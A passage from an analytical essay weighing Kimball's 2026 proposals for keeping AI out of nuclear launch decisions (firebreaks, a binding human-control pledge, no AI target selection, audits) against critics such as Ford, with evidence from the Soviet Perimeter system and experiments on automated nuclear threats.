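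An attacker would still be reckless to accept an 87% chance of nuclear retaliation. But the defender's leaders would have to plan for the 13% chance of no retaliation, and they may well overestimate what the enemy can do. Klare and Liang suggest that a country in this position might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. Its leaders would still decide whether to launch, but they would have only minutes and a strong reason not to wait.

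The recent war with Iran suggests that finding every launcher is still difficult. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a months-long contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before loitering American drones could find and destroy them. Although the United States used AI heavily, Iran kept some missiles in use. That might not reassure a nuclear power with only a few launchers.

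According to the same article, AI could shorten the warning itself. Some new missiles glide and maneuver toward their targets using navigation that the article describes as AI-enabled. They are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they can avoid sensors and get closer before anyone detects them, which could cut the time to decide to less than ten minutes.

### The claim about India and Pakistan

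In his column, Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. As a recent example, he says that India "launched such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

This would be an important precedent, but it is unconfirmed. Kimball gives no source, and he did not mention it in his speech two months earlier. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites the war as an example of growing nuclear risk. Its account describes Indian airstrikes "deep inside Pakistani territory" but identifies no nuclear-related target. It is also unclear whether Kimball means only that India hit nuclear-related infrastructure or also that it used autonomous weapons to do so, which would need separate evidence. Even if confirmed, the episode could show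 only that such attacks happen, because Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

### Would any government hand over the launch decision?

Ford calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because he thinks the decision to launch nuclear weapons is the power leaders would be least willing to give a computer. AI Frontiers also argues that political leaders trust their own judgment too much to delegate the most important decision of their lives, and that voters would punish anyone who tried. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about using AI for nuclear decisions.

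The article also cites section 1638 as one of the laws and agreements prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but this overstates the section, which is a statement of policy. Its political argument is stronger. Nuclear planners mostly choose large, fixed targets in advance, so they gain less from AI than officers hunting moving targets in a conventional war.

This objection damages Kimball's argument less than it seems to. If no leader would ever delegate a launch, promising not to changes very little, and the remaining dangers come from what leaders believe when they decide whether to launch. AI Frontiers reaches almost the same conclusion and warns that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. It also expresses confidence that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But a leader's judgment depends on what officials report, and AI may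 have shaped those reports.

Ford goes further and argues that AI could improve a president's choice. In the few minutes available, software might design a strike that spares certain targets, as an alternative to the prepared options, and estimate the civilian deaths. Ford wants to compare such a tool with the current rushed process rather than with advisers who have days to think. That comparison is fair, and Kimball, who wants to keep AI out of target selection altogether, has not addressed it.

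Ford also makes an exception to his own rule. He sees "some logic" in letting AI fight an all-out nuclear war autonomously once it has begun, to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as quickly as possible. He admits this would be inconsistent with the Biden-Xi statement. The promise may be harder to keep than he suggests if a former senior arms control official can imagine a good reason to break it.

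### The dead hand

The Soviet Union came close to delegating the decision during the Cold War. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

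Ford describes Perimeter as a "killer nuclear robot" that would launch by itself. But *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) agrees with Schwartz and Horowitz that people remained involved. In its account, three officers deep underground would fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles. Perimeter may still be in service.

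If the officers were there, Perimeter is a weaker counterexample to Ford's rule than he thinks, but it illustrates Kimball's point very well. The officers would make the final decision, so the system could arguably satisfy a promise of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". But they would be relying on a machine for the information that their country was under nuclear attack and their leaders were probably dead, and they would have little means of checking it.

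Some Americans have suggested something similar. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an AI system, with responses decided in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" (quoted in CNAS, 2019). Kimball starts from the same shortage of time but reaches the opposite conclusion. No US government has adopted the idea, but some people who work on nuclear strategy are willing to consider delegating launch decisions to a machine.

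### Could an automated threat be useful?

A leader might also automate a launch to frighten an enemy. It is hard to threaten a nuclear power convincingly with nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal, but a computer would launch regardless. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automating nuclear threats makes them more effective.

They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version, he keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

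In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public read different versions. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Of this group, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary threat.

A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, used milder wording and no longer said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

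In October 2024 the researchers gave both versions, in random order, to 117 members of Parliament. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, so automation did not make the threat more credible. But they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters.

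In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) oversimplify the results. They say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but they don't separate the MPs from the public. The evidence from the MPs is mixed, and it matters most here because they are closest to the people who would make the decision.

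The threat may also be more credible in the experiment than it would be in reality. Participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, while a real government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing. And the study measures how people respond to such a threat, not whether a leader would risk making one. Still, it suggests a motive for delegation that Ford and AI Frontiers largely overlook, and a promise not to delegate matters more if someone might be tempted to break it.

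A government that wanted to use such a system for coercion would have to announce it, because a secret system could not frighten anyone. Other countries would then know that the government had abandoned human control. Governments are much more likely to adopt software that interprets warning data, and outsiders might never find out that officers had stopped checking its results.

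## The commitments Kimball asks governments to make

Kimball published two versions of his program in 2026, a longer one in the July speech and a shorter one in the September column. The column leaves out several of the most specific measures and adds independent audits.

| Measure | Speech, July | Column, September |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control over nuclear use | Coordinated or binding | Coordinated, "ideally" binding |
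| Firebreaks in command systems | States commit to install them | States hold technical talks about them |
| AI-assisted warning physically separate from launch authority | Included | Absent |
| No AI selection of nuclear targets | Included | Absent |
| Regular reporting | To a standing group of government experts | By military officials, with no recipient named |
| Independent audits | Absent | Included |
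| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Included | Absent |
| Less prompt retaliation, and sole purpose | Included | Included |
| Freeze on strategic launchers | Included | Absent, but asks for agreements to cap and reduce arsenals |

Columns are short, so the omissions may mean little. But the change on firebreaks weakens the commitment, because governments could hold technical talks for years without installing any.

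Kimball's view of AI companies also seems to shift. In the speech, he said the men who run them have a moral duty to help but "cannot be counted on". In the column, he wants governments to act "with help from frontier AI developers", a phrase from his summary of the Rome Declaration, an appeal from the July assembly. The Arms Control Association's August newsletter quotes a line calling on developers as well as governments to act. The two positions are compatible if companies supply expertise and governments make the rules, but Kimball doesn't explain what help he wants.

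### A binding pledge

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This would rule out any system that launches by itself, including the kind of automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. Most nuclear powers have already made similar promises separately, but a joint or legally binding text would be new. Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because governments can change them.

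The closest Washington and Beijing came to such a commitment in 2026 was their November understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quoted Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That surely covers a nuclear strike, but a remark in a television interview is much weaker than a treaty.

Even a treaty would be hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether officers or software make the decision inside a command bunker. Inspectors allowed inside could examine the software, but engineers could change it after the inspectors left.

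A pledge that nobody can verify may still have some value. Officers and lawyers could cite it against proposals to automate a step, and a government that broke it would risk being exposed by its own staff. But it would do little to reassure an enemy in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in its November journal, argues for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

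### One alert, with and without a firebreak

Firebreaks are the most concrete safeguard Kimball asks for. In their 2024 brief, Klare and Liang propose separating early warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, so that a person must carry information from one to the other. Kimball wants the same separation for AI-assisted warning, along with automated barriers that block any step toward nuclear use without human approval.

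An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a faulty satellite sensor leads AI-assisted warning software to report 20 missiles heading for the United States.

Without a firebreak, the software sends its report straight into the command network. Planning software there treats the attack as confirmed, drafts several retaliatory strikes and prepares a launch message for each. When the president joins the call, the screen shows the attack as a fact. The president is still in the loop, but only the final approval is missing. If the designers had also let the system act when nobody answered, it could launch the missiles without any approval.

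With a firebreak, the report appears on a screen in the warning center, and no data link carries it further. An officer there waits for the ground radars, which show nothing, and reports a probable false alarm. The planning software never starts because it cannot receive anything from the warning system. If a software fault or an intruder still produced a launch message, the automated barrier would reject it because no human had approved it.

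The current American process already resembles the second case, since warning teams assess an alert before the president decides. Firebreaks would therefore mainly protect an existing practice while the Pentagon replaces old equipment. Klare and Liang similarly ask Congress and the executive branch to ensure that the new systems reproduce the old ones' layers of human oversight, without extra software functions that could fail in new ways.

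American missiles also have safeguards at the launch stage. Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, describes them in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (2024), a letter to *Arms Control Today*. Launch centers can send an "inhibit launch" order to a silo, and the missiles have manual locks and safing pins. The Air Force also looks for ways someone could cause an unauthorized launch, and its software rules make it far easier to stop a launch than to enable one. At least for land-based missiles, these safeguards weaken Kimball's warning that misconfigured software could cause an accidental launch. But they would not stop a valid order from a president who believed a false alarm.

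A firebreak might not stop that order either. The officer in the example had independent evidence from the radars, but it would no longer be independent if one AI model interpreted both feeds. A manual step that took one minute would also leave a president with two minutes instead of three.

Physical separation is easier to check than software because an inspector can trace cables. But nuclear powers are very unlikely to let foreigners into their warning centers, and a technician could restore the connection after an inspection. A country's own inspectors could visit repeatedly, but this would help its legislature more than its rivals. Firebreaks did not appear in the main announcements from the year's summits.

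### Keeping AI out of target selection

In the speech, Kimball asked governments not to use AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones once a nuclear war has begun. This commitment would prevent algorithms from writing the menus of options, as he fears they will. It would also stop planners from adopting a list of targets chosen by software months before a crisis, when there is time to examine each target but few people may do so.

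The boundary is unclear, however. An image-recognition model might find a mobile launcher, and a planner might then add it to the list. Kimball's wording seems to allow this because a person makes the selection, even though the planner may never have learned of the launcher without AI.

Kimball's ban also has a drawback, because it would probably prohibit Ford's proposed tool for designing strikes with fewer civilian deaths. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, who wrote with Slovic about human fallibility, sees opportunities for AI to make nuclear planning more efficient but insists on human judgment in critical decisions. A narrower rule could let software estimate the effects of a strike that people had designed but forbid it to propose one.

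Other countries could not check whether a government followed either rule, because a finished target list doesn't show who or what compiled it. Domestic oversight is more realistic. Lawyers already review American war plans, and although Kimball does not propose it, planners could give them a record of how each target was chosen and which software contributed.

### Reports and audits

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their command systems and on their own efforts to reduce the risks. In the speech, he said these reports should go to a standing group of government experts, which would also discuss further limits.

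Kimball builds on UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, adopted on December 1, 2025, which urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that command systems with AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding. A government could satisfy its request with a single document, whereas Kimball's version would require governments to keep disclosing information about their actual systems.

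To write a report, officials would have to find out which AI tools they had, which may be difficult in such a large command network. Reports might also correct exaggerated fears about what a rival had automated, if the rival's statements were believable. They would not stop a false alarm or a bad recommendation.

Disclosure can also expose weaknesses. José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender discussed this "transparency paradox" in a December 2025 *Arms Control Today* article that Kimball cites. For example, a government that described how its software recognizes missile plumes could help an enemy design decoys or tamper with the training data. Disclosing what the software is allowed to do would be safer. A statement that no AI drafts nuclear options would help an attacker little, but other governments would have to trust that it was true.

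The audits in the September column might build some of that trust. Kimball says they should ensure that "best practices are being followed", but he does not say who would carry them out. Without agreed definitions, the auditors would also have no common standard to apply.

According to Shanahan, no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and exercises and wargames are crucial but not enough. Even well-informed auditors could therefore test individual programs and still miss a failure that appears only when many programs interact under stress.

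The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, in which each government examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could lead to mistaken or unauthorized use. Governments can conduct these reviews in secret and without waiting for their rivals, which makes them easier to accept than foreign audits. The reviews would reassure other countries less, but they could reveal a dangerous connection between two systems, and that alone would justify them.

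### Autonomous weapons

In his speech, Kimball also calls for binding rules that require human oversight of autonomous weapons and compliance with international law at all times. These rules are partly meant to reduce nuclear risk, because a drone could attack a nuclear missile launcher or command center by mistake.

Klare and Liang add a rule that any autonomous weapon should deactivate itself when it loses radio contact with its human controllers. This would stop a lost drone from attacking a nuclear site, but it would also let an enemy disable a whole fleet by jamming its radios. Militaries want autonomy partly to keep weapons working when their radios are jammed, so they have a strong reason to resist the rule. Compliance would again be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

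Kimball says the major military powers have generally resisted binding rules. The summits on military AI that produced the Seoul declaration continued in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, but he considers their agenda too broad and says they lack American, Russian and Chinese support. General Assembly Resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI, which he calls "similarly inconclusive".

### Why the program includes nuclear policy

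None of these measures gives a president much more time, so Kimball asks nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If a president waits, a false alarm becomes clear when no missiles arrive. Waiting works even if the software, the officers and the president have all made the same mistake, which makes it the broadest protection Kimball proposes.

Costlow defends the option to launch under attack. He argues that an enemy trying to destroy American missiles in their silos might use thousands of warheads on empty silos, and that this uncertainty helps deter an attack. He also stresses that launching is only one of the president's options. The argument has some force, but an attacker would still face retaliation from submarines if the silos were destroyed. The case for the option therefore depends on whether the extra deterrence from the silos outweighs the risk of launching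 on a false alarm, and neither Costlow nor Kimball offers an estimate.

If Washington decided not to launch on warning, a president could gain time to think, whether or not the change was public. Announcing it might make Russia worry less about an American launch caused by a false alarm, but Washington would lose the uncertainty that Costlow values. A secret change would keep that uncertainty but would not reassure Russia.

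A government with a sole purpose policy declares that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. The policy addresses entanglement because the government would have less reason to respond with nuclear weapons if a conventional strike recommended by AI damaged one of its nuclear command centers. Its leaders might still use them if they took the damage as the beginning of a nuclear attack. The policy is only a declaration, and nobody could be sure that a government losing a war would keep to it.

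US planning may be moving in another direction. The association's August newsletter cites an NBC News report on the Pentagon's nuclear strategy review, led by Elbridge Colby. Colby reportedly wants less emphasis on massive strikes against an enemy's nuclear forces, which Kimball would welcome, but he also wants more credible options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. Those options would fit poorly with sole purpose if they were meant partly to stop a conventional attack.

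In his speech, Kimball also proposes that the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, including silos that do not yet contain missiles, and France and Britain together have about 96. He argues that a freeze would leave every country able to deter an attack and would improve the conditions for talks, including those on AI.

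Countries could check a freeze mostly with satellites and other remote intelligence, which makes it far easier to verify than limits on software. Better AI for finding mobile launchers would help verify the freeze, but it would also make their owner more afraid of losing them in a first strike. A limit on launchers would not stop a frightened country from putting more warheads on each missile, which is the response Klare and Liang expect.

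Trump has proposed counting warheads instead of launchers. In May he raised the idea of a three-way cap with Xi and said he got a "very positive response", according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China has long argued that its arsenal is too small to belong in such talks, as The Irish Times reported in *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). It has more than 600 warheads, roughly one-eighth as many as the United States or Russia, which each have over 5,000. But by Kimball's figures it has more than two-thirds as many launchers as either country, so its argument is much weaker if the talks concern launchers.

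Kimball writes that progress is impossible without sustained dialogue among the major nuclear powers. That is true of a freeze or a treaty, but not of everything he wants. The United States could ban AI from target selection or keep its warning software disconnected from launch systems without asking China or Russia. Tying these easier steps too closely to disarmament could delay them.

### One fallible leader

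Human control does not guarantee a sensible decision, and Kimball concedes in the speech that the world is already vulnerable to "potentially irrational behavior" by the few people with sole authority to order a nuclear strike. His measures would leave that authority in place.

In 2025 a group of Nobel laureates urged a two-person rule for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Launch crews already follow such a rule, but the president does not. A second person could stop an irrational leader, which a firebreak cannot do. But two people who read the same false report might both approve a launch, and a firebreak might have kept the report from reaching them.

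The rule would be hard to apply during a missile attack, because the second person might be out of reach and the two would have only minutes to agree. It would be much more practical if the country had given up prompt retaliation, as would most attempts to improve a president's judgment.

### What governments did in 2026

The year's NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document. According to Kimball, the five recognized nuclear powers got rid of every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue".

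Washington suggested talks among all five, while China said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect it to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia, according to a February report on SpaceWar. Kimball would accept five-way negotiations but doesn't want them to replace bilateral ones, which he thinks could produce results sooner.

The September summit between Trump and Xi fell short of the talks Kimball had urged. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists the White House outcomes, which include the general AI dialogue and the incident channel but nothing on AI in nuclear command. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,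 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such communications could help after a false alarm or a drone accident.

At the Trump-Xi summit, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", but analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. David Sacks, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (2026) that the leaders had made no headway on regulating AI.

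In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. A declaration published by China's foreign ministry promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). This was a notable change for China from February. The leaders announced no arms control agreement, and Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, reported no immediate breakthroughs.

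By December, the United States and China had a dialogue on AI and a separate one with Russia on nuclear risk. Neither has a public mandate to discuss AI in nuclear command, though officials could raise it in either. The Arms Control Association titled its December editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
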